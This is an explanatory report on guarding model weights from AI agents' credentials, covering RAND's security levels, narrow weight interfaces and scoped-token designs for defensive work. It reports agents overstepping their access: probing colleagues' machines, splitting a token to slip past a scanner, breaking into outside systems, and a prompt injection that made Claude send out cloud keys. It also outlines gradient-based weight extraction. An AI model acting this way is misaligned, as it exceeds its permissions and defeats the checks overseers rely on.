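# Keeping AI agents' credentials away from model weight storage

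## How an AI agent's credentials can reach model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines without its maker's safeguards, so AI companies restrict access to the systems that store them. These companies now give much of their internal work to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other services. An agent acts with credentials, such as passwords, keys, tokens or account roles, which prove to a computer system who is making a request. If one of an agent's credentials also gives access to the weight storage, the agent can copy the weights, and so can anyone who can steer the agent.

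Keeping agents' credentials away from model weights is mostly ordinary computer security, and most of the methods predate AI agents. Agents change how many actors inside a company hold credentials and how those actors behave when something blocks them.

### What a thief gains, and where the copies sit

The US research organization RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, for its study *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND argues for guarding weights above all else because using stolen weights costs far less than rebuilding the model. A rival who wants to rebuild a model needs the training data, the algorithmic improvements and the computing, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief who has the weights needs only computers to run the model, at an estimated cost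 of under half a cent per 750 words or so, and the model's architecture (its structure before training), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The thief can then use the model without any filter or monitoring, and the company can't take the weights back. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

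Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. They run to terabytes, so copying them takes time and shows up in network traffic, and RAND judged that most people who use weights don't need unrestricted read access to the files. Know-how is harder to contain because, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out, it is spread across source code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can leak through a short conversation. An agent that works in a company's code already has access to much of the know-how, but not necessarily to the weights.

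A company holds many copies of a model's weights. During training, the cluster (the linked machines that do the training) keeps the current weights in its chips' memory. It also saves copies, called checkpoints, to storage at intervals so that a crash does not lose the run. One run can leave many checkpoints, which researchers also load to test them or train them further. After training, the inference servers, which answer users' requests, each load all or part of a copy, and a popular service needs many of these servers. They have to stay online for customers, which limits how far a company can isolate them. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, including targeting an extra copy with weaker protection. Research agents are probably most likely to come into contact with weights in the checkpoint store, because ordinary research tasks involve using it.

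### How agents come to hold credentials

A storage system allows or denies a request based on what the accompanying credential permits, not on who is using it. Large companies usually bundle permissions into account roles, so that everyone on a research team, for example, can read the same code and submit jobs to the same cluster. Many roles carry standing privilege, which is access that someone holds all the time, whether or not a current task needs it. Standing privilege saves a researcher who needs a checkpoint twice a month from requesting access each time, but it also lets any program running under the role read that checkpoint on any day.

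The simplest route is for an agent to inherit its user's session. The researcher logs in and starts the agent, and every command the agent runs counts as the researcher's own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident with an internal model built to work for very long periods. When the model found that a resource it had been using was gone, it began logging in to other machines in its owner's part of the cluster, and then tried machines belonging to other employees, without a good reason for either. The attempts on colleagues' machines failed. OpenAI does not explain why, but one would expect this pattern if the agent had the same access as its owner. OpenAI rated the incident as low in severity, and the company's new monitoring system missed it in a test.

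Agents also find keys in configuration files, colleagues' scripts and command histories. RAND's list, written with human attackers in mind, includes the use of exposed credentials, and an agent can search a file system far more thoroughly than most people would. According to NDTV, the Indian broadcaster, Anthropic's report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model described "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens in internal pilot usage". Agents can also evade scanners that look for keys. In another case that OpenAI described, its long-running model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem when a scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the attempt. The model split the token into two fragments, disguised them and rejoined them at the moment of use, so that the whole token never appeared as one string. Its reasoning included the explicit aim of getting past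 the scanner.

Some agents have a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. For example, an agent that restarts failed training jobs overnight has no human session to inherit, so an administrator creates an account for it. In principle this is the cleanest arrangement, because the permissions can be narrow and the logs show which agent did what. But an account that restarts training jobs may well need to read checkpoints, which contain model weights, and it stays logged in around the clock.

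Credentials can also pass from agent to agent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Unless the company's systems issue a separate credential at each handover, the receiving agent uses the delegating agent's credentials.

### How much work agents do inside AI companies

Anthropic published detailed figures on its use of AI agents in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, meaning that a person gives high-level instructions and supervises while the AI does most of the work. 杨, in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, adds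 that the share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August, and that Claude did not operate with full autonomy in any of the measured work. About 30,000 agents were working at the same time in August, and Anthropic analyzed more than a billion of their decisions from that month. Its monitors blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. That rate measures how often the monitors stopped an agent, not how often agents did something harmful.

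Other companies mostly report how much of their code AI writes. The Decoder reports that AI wrote 75% of Google's new code in 2026, up from 25% in October 2024, with human developers reviewing the result (*Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*). Leading engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic told Nolan (2026) that AI writes all of their code, though they spoke for themselves and not for their companies (*Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). Code share is a poor guide to the risk here because a model can write code in a chat window without holding any credential, whereas each of 30,000 running agents needs one to do its work.

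Companies have good reason to avoid interrupting those agents. METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate is uncertain because it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even the low end would make a company reluctant to have agents stop and wait for permission.

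A company's internal agents can also be more capable than anything its customers use. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes an unreleased model, stronger than Claude Mythos 5, that Anthropic's staff were already using heavily in August to write software and automate engineering.

### Two threats to the same store

An outsider can steer an agent by prompt injection, which means planting instructions for the agent in material it reads, such as a web page, a bug report or a code library's documentation. The outsider needs no credentials because the agent already has them. In 2024 RAND counted prompts that trigger code execution among the ways to steal weights, but left out other kinds of prompt injection as less likely to play a part. That distinction was sensible for chatbots but is much harder to make for an agent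 that runs commands all day, since almost any instruction it accepts can end in code execution.

An agent can also exceed its task with no outsider involved, as happened in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. Later that month, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models under test had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, one of them a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Sabin (2026), in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, reported that the OpenAI agents were after test answers and the scoring system, not weights.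 But an agent with a narrow goal may still copy a checkpoint because it is useful for reaching that goal.

The same access limits apply to both threats because the storage system cannot detect the motive behind a read request. If the credential does not permit the read, the system refuses it, whether the request comes from a researcher, an agent under an outsider's influence or an agent that has strayed from its task. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reflects this in its chapter on misaligned models, which lists model weight security among the measures that block harmful actions in internal use, alongside sandboxing (running an agent in a closed-off environment) and reviews of code changes.

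Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the OpenAI incident, told Sabin that concentrating only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for holes if their motives stay the same. The argument seems right about sandboxes, which must withstand everything an agent tries from inside. It applies somewhat less to a missing permission, because an agent with no credential for the checkpoint store must first find one or find a flaw in the access system, though both do happen. Still, the other defenses may be weak in this setting. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI as saying that models in use inside AI companies have not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that internal safeguards are often missing.

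### A researcher's agent and the checkpoint store

A small oversight can give an agent access to model weights. In a hypothetical case, a researcher asks an agent to find out why a new model scores worse than its predecessor on a mathematics test. The agent runs in the research environment, the machines and accounts that staff and agents use to write code and run experiments. The researcher's role gives access to the code, the experiment logs and the job queue. It also permits listing and reading everything in the checkpoint store, because the researcher needed a checkpoint months ago and nobody removed the permission.

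1. The agent starts in the researcher's session and inherits the role.
2. Something turns it toward the weights. Under prompt injection, the agent opens a bug report that contains an instruction to gather any model files within reach. With no outsider involved, the logs fail to explain the lower score, and the agent sets out to compare the two models' weights directly.
3. The agent asks the checkpoint store for a list of its contents. The store finds the role valid and returns the list, which includes an unreleased model that the researcher has never worked on.
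4. The agent reads the files and writes a copy to a disk in the research environment.
5. The copy gets out. An injected agent uploads it to the outsider's server. An agent acting unprompted might put it in a shared folder, or just leave it on the disk, where other agents and any later intruder can read it.

Up to the fourth step, the agent has not exploited a software flaw or used a stolen password. In the logs, its activity looks like a researcher reading files that the researcher's role permits.

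A scoped token, a credential that permits only specified actions on specified resources, would stop the agent at the listing request. The company would give the agent a token for the code and the relevant logs instead of the researcher's role, and the store would refuse any other request. The scope has to fit the task, so if the task requires two checkpoints, the token should cover only those two. The researcher's own credential must also be out of the agent's reach, because an agent that searches for tokens could find it and gain broader access.

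Separate environments would block the same request even if the agent found the researcher's credential. The checkpoint store would sit in a weight-handling environment, a separate set of machines and accounts that store, load or move weights, and the researcher's everyday role would have no access to that environment. The weak point is the crossing between the two environments, because research code has to go in and results have to come out, and agents write much of that code.

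A narrow weight interface is software that lets users run a few fixed operations on weights without reading or copying the files. With one in place, the agent could still see the list, but the fourth step would fail because the interface has no operation for reading a file. The agent could have the interface run the mathematics test on both models and return the scores, which is most of what the task calls for. The interface does not prevent distillation, which is also on RAND's list and means training an imitation model on the original's answers.

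Multi-party authorization, a rule that an action needs the approval of at least two people, would block the read at the fourth step until a second person approved it. An agent can't get past this by persistence alone, but a careless approver might let it through, because a request to read checkpoints looks routine when it comes in a researcher's name during an evaluation. People couldn't review every request from thousands of agents, so the rule has to cover only rare actions. The approvals also have to come from people, because if a colleague's agent can approve the request in the colleague's session, the read may go ahead without any human having looked at it.

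## RAND's design for weight storage: few copies and narrow interfaces

Much of the published work on storing weights starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by RAND. RAND interviewed 14 senior staff of AI companies, six government specialists in information security, six security experts from industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI organizations and two specialists in insider threats. The study covers security measures from locked doors to passwords, but its rules for the weights themselves mostly follow from the ideas of keeping few copies and letting people use the weights without reading the files.

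### Five levels of security

RAND worked backward from the attacker. It sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and asked the experts how likely each class was to succeed with each of the 38 ways of stealing weights. A countermeasure then went into the lowest level whose attackers had more than about a 20 percent chance of succeeding with the method it guards against. RAND adjusted the results in further rounds with the experts. Each security level (SL) includes all the measures of the levels below it:

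- SL1 should stop amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who attack many targets at random.
- SL2 should stop most professionals who make opportunistic attempts with moderate effort.
- SL3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which the top countries can carry out more than 100 times a year.
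- SL5 should stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

RAND offers the levels as a rough guide, not a certification standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the attackers in SL5. RAND judged that no company could reach SL5 in 2024.

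SL3 matters most for agents because SL2 does not cover insiders, even though RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. An agent that runs under an employee's account role has an insider's access and may have hacking skills that few employees have, so SL3 is probably the minimum a company should aim for.

### Limiting the copies

At SL1, a company can keep its weights mainly with an ordinary cloud provider if it controls access to them and logs who uses them. SL2 bars weights from laptops and other local devices. The weights stay encrypted on servers with built-in access control, and nobody may turn them into "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system". But the whole development team can have access, and a researcher may copy the weights to another server if the new copy follows the same rules. The company must either block copies that break the rules or regularly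 search its network for them.

At SL3, researchers can no longer copy the weights freely. The company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and production, on machines that do not also run less secure applications. Anyone who needs another full copy, for example to open a new data center, must get approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. Each approval covers a fixed number of copies.

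In the earlier example, an agent copies an unreleased model to a disk in the research environment. At SL2, the company might not find the copy until its next search, after the agent had already uploaded it. At SL3, the agent should have no way to make the copy.

This rule is hard to apply to checkpoints because a training run saves them automatically, and executives can't approve every save. Instead, they would have to approve the training system's permission to write to one store, and that store would have to prevent the files from leaving.

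### What a narrow interface accepts and refuses

At SL3, RAND's design no longer lets even authorized users read the weight files directly. RAND proposes three other ways for them to work, and the security team can add or reject options.

One option is a narrow weight interface in the strict sense, a service that the security team has reviewed and found hard to abuse. For ordinary use of the model, the service accepts text and returns only the model's output or its scores for possible next words.

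Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, requires two more operations:

1. The researcher sends x, a set of numbers that represents the input text. The service runs the model and returns the output of its final layer, h = f(x; W), where W stands for the weights.
2. The researcher's own code compares h with the desired output and computes a loss L, a number that measures the error. It sends the service ∂L/∂h, which describes how the loss changes with each part of the output. The service works backward through the model and returns ∂L/∂x, the equivalent for the input.

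The service can update W itself, so the researcher can train the model without receiving the weights. But these operations still reveal information about the weights. If the model were a single linear layer, h = Wx, a researcher could set one entry of x to 1 and the rest to 0, and the service would return one column of W. Repeating this for every entry would recover the whole layer. Real models have many layers with nonlinear steps between them, which makes extraction much harder, but RAND still reserves these operations for trusted researchers. It also lists weight extraction through gradients and outputs as an unsolved problem for SL5 hardware.

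The service has to refuse some requests that look harmless. RAND's simplest example is code that returns a single weight by its position in the file. A user can run it for every position and copy all the weights. Another example is code that runs the model with any loss function the user supplies and returns the result. An engineer could write a loss function whose result encodes some of the weights, then call it repeatedly to extract more.

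RAND's other two options let code read the weights but restrict what can leave. In one, users upload any code to a server that holds the weights, and an egress limit keeps the total output below, for example, 1 percent of the weights' size per year. In the other, engineers work in a room with a computer or network that has no outside connections. They can run anything there and see all the results, but they can't bring electronic devices in or out. This assumes that people can't carry much away in memory or on paper.

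Any of these protections can fail if its own code has a flaw. RAND therefore wants the code that touches the weights to be short and simple, with as little outside software as possible. At least two people must approve each change to it, and there must be no way around the rule, such as a "force submit" button or direct access to the files. SL4 adds a waiting period, for example 24 hours, between when a change is proposed and when it can be approved. RAND meant the delay to stop an attacker who controls several employees' devices from pushing a change through overnight. It is at least as useful against agents, which can propose and approve changes in minutes if they have access to two employees' sessions.

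### Hardware limits and disconnected networks

From SL4 upward, RAND stops relying on software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. The company keeps the weights in a physically separate setup, and cables or other hardware cap the data rate on every connection out of it. The experts debated these caps heatedly, with some considering them extremely useful while barely hindering legitimate work, and others considering them ineffective and harmful. Requests to the model pass through specialized chips that can't run arbitrary code and offer only a simple interface for using the model and, if necessary, fine-tuning it. RAND also recommends confidential computing, which protects weights inside the processor while the model runs.

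SL4's advantage over SL3 is clearest when an agent finds a software flaw. If the interface is an ordinary program, the flaw may give the agent control of the server and everything on it. With SL4 hardware, the agent would still be limited by a slow cable that no command can speed up. RAND also suggests that the company test the protected setup by planting software inside it that tries to copy itself and contact an internet address, which closely resembles what a misbehaving agent would do.

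At SL5, the company uses a completely isolated network to train its models and do any research that needs to read the weights. Several people must approve anything that leaves the network, no more than 50 gigabytes may leave in a month, and nobody works with the system alone. Outside connections are acceptable only for critical production uses.

A model that answers users can't run in complete isolation, so RAND proposes keeping its weights in a device modeled on hardware security modules. Companies already keep their most important encryption keys in these tamper-resistant boxes, which use a key without revealing it. The new device would permit only inference and limited fine-tuning. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. RAND counts internal use as production use, so a company's own agents would run on models inside these devices and have no more access to the weights than a customer.

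### Which research jobs need the files

RAND claims that most uses of the weights don't need unrestricted read access, but it doesn't count those uses. One can test the claim by sorting common research jobs by what each needs from the weight store.

| Job | What has to leave the store | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Running an evaluation | Answers or scores | A service that accepts text and returns text |
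| Fine-tuning with a standard method | Outputs and gradients during training | The service's two training operations |
| Inspecting activations | Selected values, or a summary of them | Custom code on a server with an egress limit or in an isolated room |
| Testing a new training method | Measurements, and sometimes internal values | A newly reviewed operation, or custom code under the same limits |
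| Copying a checkpoint | The whole file | No interface; approval by several people for each copy |

The clearest support for RAND's claim comes from evaluations, such as the earlier mathematics test, and from most other work that treats the model as a finished product. Standard fine-tuning also fits the claim, although companies would have to rebuild their training software around the two operations.

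Activations are the values a model computes internally as it processes text, and researchers inspect them to learn how the model arrives at its answers. A service could return activations from a chosen layer, but researchers often want to change the computation midway or invent new analyses. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging and this kind of research doesn't meet the requirements of any of its three options, because the software gives full access to the weights.

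The claim therefore seems right if one counts requests, since evaluations and ordinary use of a model far outnumber attempts to study its internals. It is weaker for research into new methods, which makes up much of the work at a leading AI company, because a fixed list of operations can't include methods that haven't been invented yet. A company can partly avoid this problem by developing new methods on small models whose weights are not worth stealing, and RAND's rules don't cover research on smaller models. But some results only appear in the largest models, so a few researchers will always need more than the text service.

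### How many people should have access

The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should be allowed to access the weights. Some insisted that a company can't secure its weights unless it cuts that number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others replied that such a cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

RAND's estimates help explain the stricter view. On average, the experts gave a capable criminal group a 60 to 80 percent chance of advancing a theft by bribing or persuading someone at an ordinary technology company with basic security. Each additional person with access is someone else a thief could approach. For example, if each person independently had a 1 percent chance per year of helping a thief, knowingly or not, the chance that at least one of n people did so in a year would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 18 percent for 20 people and 63 percent for 100.

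RAND argues that better interfaces ease the trade-off, because a person who can only submit text is far less dangerous than one who can copy files. At SL3, it therefore limits the number of people by type of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code under an egress limit, up to 50 may work directly with the weights in an isolated room, and up to 20 may make copies. The text service has no cap, since the public uses it indirectly.

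This gives the stricter experts roughly what they wanted for copying, where one dishonest person can do the most damage, and gives the other experts a workable number for everyday research. The compromise is sensible, but it depends on the company building the interfaces. If a company adopts the cap of 100 while its researchers still use software that reads the files directly, its only protection is the limit on how many people have access, and the illustration above suggests that 100 is too many for that to be enough.

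### When each authorized person runs many agents

RAND's caps limit the number of people with access. If each of the 100 people who may run custom code starts 50 agents under their own credentials, 5,000 agents can run code against the weights while the company still complies with the letter of the rule.

The arithmetic used for people also fails for agents because agents' failures are not independent. If fifty copies of a model read the same poisoned documentation, they may all follow the planted instruction at once. This could also defeat rules that require two separate judgments, for example when one copy reviews an interface change that another proposed.

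The measures that depend on human nature are the hardest to transfer to agents. For SL3, RAND recommends background checks for all employees, extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights, and warnings that the company will prosecute tampering. It cites US Defense Department research on employees convicted of taking data, which found that people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases. Prosecution does not deter an agent, and an agent that runs for an hour has no colleagues to notice worrying behavior. The nearest equivalents are testing the underlying model before it gets access and monitoring what each agent does. The isolated room is also less effective against agents, because an agent can store far more than a person can remember. An agent working there would have to run entirely inside the room and keep its working files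 and logs there.

Rules about credentials transfer better to agents. RAND says that nobody should have persistent access at SL3 and that permissions should need periodic renewal, which suits agents well if they can't renew their own. From SL2 on, staff who use the weights must also confirm their identity with a hardware security key, either for every interaction or whenever a short time, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last confirmation. Many of these keys require a physical touch, which an agent can't supply. But if each confirmation lasts 60 seconds, an agent could send thousands of requests after its user touches the key once.

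Speed limits can conflict with the good practice of giving each agent its own credential. At SL3, RAND limits how fast any one credential can query the model, and estimates that a thief limited to 100 tokens (word fragments) per second would probably need months to extract the weights. Separate credentials make the logs clearer, but they also give each agent its own allowance. If 1,000 agents pooled their output, they could finish in about two hours a theft that would take one agent three months. The limit should therefore apply to each person together with all of that person's agents, and to the company as a whole. RAND already suggests something close to this when it recommends looking for unusual activity across all users at once.

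Official guidance on insiders has begun to cover software. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that AI models will pose the same insider risks as human staff, and points out that the US government's definition includes harm that an insider causes "unwittingly". That would cover an agent manipulated by prompt injection as well as one that strays from its task. RAND's insider program draws on a guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which has now revised it for the first time since 2020. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the revision comes as the number of AI agents operating inside companies is growing fast.

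The text service in RAND's design depends least on how many people have access, because it does not release the weight files to anyone. A reasonable way to adapt the rest of the design would be to give agents only that service by default and not let them inherit a person's wider access. An agent could still write an analysis that needs to read the weights, but a named person would have to submit it and take responsibility for the output.

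### The SL5 Task Force's enclaves and sensitivity levels

The most detailed later work on RAND's levels comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025 to help leading AI companies be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The task force wrote its draft standard with agents in mind because the main use case is a company close to fully automating its AI research. Contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though neither they nor their companies necessarily endorse the result.

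*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) places all work on the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The weights sit within this network in "Weight Enclaves", which have even stricter rules. AI models conduct their research experiments elsewhere on the network, in confined environments with limited privileges. Agents can write and test code freely there, but only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed can run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code in an enclave interactively.

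This is stricter than RAND's isolated room, where engineers can run any code. A researcher who studies activations would have to send each new analysis through testing and signing. This adds considerable protection because an agent inside the network can't simply start a program that reads the weights. But the tests have to catch harmful code that looks useful, and agents may write more code than people can review.

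Thiergart and colleagues warn that even with signed code, someone could get data out by combining operations that are each permitted, which they call a "composition attack". They say that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. The chip's built-in software could check that operations run in an approved order. Another possible remedy is to merge several operations into a single program and verify that it can't leak data, either alone or in combination with others. Their draft leaves open whether either approach can handle training, fine-tuning and research on a model's internal workings.

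The draft also requires two people to authorize critical operations on weights, and at least one must be a custodian with the highest of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. The company assigns each job a level based on the access it involves. Higher levels bring deeper vetting and closer monitoring, and the highest adds restrictions that continue after the person leaves the company. Luis Cosio of the Task Force's technical staff, who posts on Hacker News as luiscosio, instead describes a system in which the company labels its weights, training data, evaluation sets and agent tools by sensitivity. Each label determines who can use the asset, where it can run and whether two people must approve. The two descriptions are compatible, because a job's level can depend on the most sensitive asset it involves.

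A label on agent tools is particularly useful because the software that starts agents and gives them credentials may not look sensitive. Anyone who can change that software can change what thousands of agents have access to. If those agents can reach the weights, the software needs protection as strong as the weights do.

Another Hacker News user objected that locking down weights is futile because attackers can always exploit a model by querying it. Cosio replied that the group is testing very slow connections for queries, though not as a practical measure for today's models. The user is right that storage rules do not prevent misuse through queries, but a company can monitor and cut off someone who queries its model, which it can't do to someone who has the weights.

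According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at leading AI companies falls short of SL5, and on the default path companies will probably automate AI research before they reach it. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5 sooner. RAND also expects that companies will probably need help from the national security community.

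The draft standard also leaves a gap for agents. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models as a distinct insider threat but include no measures specific to them in this version, reasoning that defenses against states largely overlap with defenses against such models. That is mostly true of signed code and slow connections, which work the same way against any intruder, but less true of the sensitivity levels, because an agent has no job and can't be interviewed for vetting. If an agent inherits its user's level, a custodian's agent gets a custodian's access. A company could close this gap by basing an agent's access on the asset labels and the environment it runs in, so that no agent in the research environment gets a credential for the weights, however senior its user.

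## Agent platforms that issue short-lived, limited tokens

A storage system can treat an agent more strictly than its user only if it can distinguish the agent's requests from the user's. Agents therefore need their own credentials, limited to the task, and must not be able to obtain anyone else's. Two agent platforms described in 2026, Anthropic's Managed Agents and NVIDIA's NemoClaw, meet part of this need. Both companies built them for general use, such as work on code repositories and business software, rather than for research on unreleased models, but the same mechanisms could control a research agent's access to a checkpoint store.

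### Anthropic's vault

Managed Agents is a hosted service for long tasks. A program called the harness calls the model and routes its tool calls, while the agent's code runs in a separate sandbox. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that an early version put everything in one container, so the agent's code ran next to the credentials. A prompt injection only had to get the model to read its own environment. An attacker who got the tokens could then start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them.

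Anthropic moved the tokens to where code in the sandbox can't reach them instead of relying on the obvious remedy, narrower tokens. A limited token is safe only if the model can't do much with it, and that assumption gets weaker as models improve.

An agent can easily give away a credential it can read. *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the file that holds Amazon cloud keys and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, the model's own defenses had nothing unusual to detect.

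Managed Agents uses two methods to keep tokens away from the agent. For code repositories, the platform uses the access token to copy the repository into the sandbox and set up the connection, so the agent can fetch and submit code without handling the token. The token could still be exposed, because Git, the version-control program, can save it in a settings file that the agent could read. For other tools, the platform keeps the tokens in a vault outside the sandbox. The agent calls tools through a proxy. The proxy receives a token tied to the session, fetches the matching credential from the vault and calls the tool, so neither the agent nor the harness has access to the credential.

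In the web version of Claude Code, the sandbox holds only a limited credential for a proxy, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*. The proxy checks that credential and the content of the request, for example whether the agent is pushing code only to the permitted branch, and then attaches the real token.

These designs are not yet the norm. VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials* reports that in most deployments that connect agents to company tools, the credentials still pass through the agent.

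### NVIDIA's gateway

NVIDIA describes NemoClaw as an open-source reference stack for running always-on agents in sandboxes. A gateway manages the sandboxes and enforces policy. According to NVIDIA's *Credential Storage*, only the gateway stores credentials. The agent sees a placeholder instead of the key for an outside service, and a proxy substitutes the real key as the request leaves. Even the operator can't read a stored key back from the command line. This improves on the setup NVIDIA still described in April 2026, which kept keys in a file in the operator's home directory.

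The sandbox also blocks one common way of picking up credentials by accident. A machine rented from Amazon's cloud can fetch credentials for its assigned role from a fixed internal address, so any program on the machine can get the machine's rights. NVIDIA disables this inside the sandbox and tells operators not to open the address. This helps protect weights, since a machine in a research cluster may well have a role that can read checkpoints, but fixed access keys, shared profiles and single sign-on credentials still work if they are present in the sandbox.

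Remote installation protects credentials less well. The installation command can't read secrets back from the gateway, so the operator has to supply them again. NVIDIA's command also forwards any Hugging Face token in the operator's environment, to support work with models that have restricted downloads. This puts a credential for model weights on the machine that hosts the agent.

Both platforms protect a credential better than they protect the resources it gives access to. If the proxy attached a key with full read access to the checkpoint store, an agent could copy every model there without seeing the key. Hiding the key stops the agent from using it elsewhere or passing it to an outsider, but only the key's own limits and any checks the proxy makes restrict what the agent can do through the proxy. NVIDIA recommends short-lived or narrow credentials "where the upstream service supports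 them", so limiting the credential is left to the operator and the outside service.

### Issuing a token, step by step

Large companies already have a way to issue narrow tokens to their own programs, and it works for agents too. In the earlier mathematics test example, the researcher's agent needs the test logs of both models.

1. The agent's sandbox starts. An identity service checks which machine it runs on, which software it contains and which account started it, and then issues a signed identity document.
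2. The platform sends this document to a broker, together with a token that represents the researcher, and requests read access to the two logs.
3. The broker checks the request against the company's policy.
4. If the policy allows it, the broker signs a new token for this access only.
5. A proxy outside the sandbox keeps the token. When the agent asks for a log, the proxy attaches the token and forwards the request, and the log store checks the signature and the limits.

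The first step often follows SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs. SPIFFE gives each running program a name that looks like a web address, such as spiffe://lab.example/research/agent/4821, and a short-lived document that proves the name. The program can get the document without a stored password, so there is none for an agent to find in a configuration file.

The broker's part can follow OAuth token exchange. OAuth is the standard that lets people give an app access to their calendar without telling it their password. In an exchange, a program hands in one token and receives another, usually with narrower rights. The new token can name both the person and the program acting for that person, so the logs show that agent 4821 read the file on the researcher's behalf. In the example, it would contain the following:

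| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Acts for | The researcher |
| Acting program | Agent 4821 |
| Audience | The log store |
| Action | Read |
| Resources | Test logs of the two models |
| Expiry | 15 minutes after issue |

The audience is the service that should accept the token. If the agent managed to send this token to the checkpoint store, the store would reject it without checking the permitted actions.

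The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body, warns that OAuth and similar systems assume predictable programs and a single identity behind each request. Token exchange largely solves the identity problem, but unpredictability is harder to handle. An administrator can list an ordinary program's permissions once, whereas an agent may discover halfway through a task that it needs a third log. If the agent can gain access by rewriting the task description, a prompt-injected agent can gain more access the same way. The broker should therefore take the token's limits from the researcher's request or a fixed template, and ask the researcher before widening them.

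### The overlap of three sets of rights

An agent that acts for a person should have only the rights that the person, the agent and the task have in common:

effective rights = U ∩ A ∩ T

Here U is the set of the user's rights, A is the set of rights the company allows that kind of agent, T is the set of rights the task needs, and ∩ means the overlap. The researcher's agent would end up with these rights:

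| Resource | User | Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code for the mathematics test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Test logs of the two models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Logs of other experiments | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Job queue | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Checkpoint store | Yes | No | No | Refused |

The rule includes the user's rights so that people can't use an agent to open anything they aren't allowed to open themselves. The agent's rights limit every agent of the same kind, including a weight custodian's agent.

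Anthropic has not settled whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit the user's permissions, and suspects the answer is a blend of the two. The overlap rule is one such blend. In Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent, the user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain. The virtual machine that runs the agent's code gets a limited token for each session, and that token can be revoked without affecting the user's own access.

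The same rule should apply when one agent delegates to another. The second agent gets only those of the first agent's effective rights that the subtask needs, and its token expires no later than the first agent's. No agent in a chain can then gain rights through delegation, unlike in Anthropic's early design, where a stolen token could open an unrestricted session.

For weights, a company should add an explicit denial, D, which covers every action on weight storage for every agent identity:

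effective rights = (U ∩ A ∩ T) − D

In the example, the overlap already excludes the checkpoint store, but permissions change. An administrator fixing a broken workflow may give agents read access to all research storage without noticing that this includes checkpoints. In the large cloud providers' access systems, a denial generally overrides any permission, so a rule denying agents access to the checkpoint store would still block them.

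The denial has no effect if the agent finds the researcher's own credential, so the store still has to refuse the researcher's everyday role and any request from a machine in the research environment.

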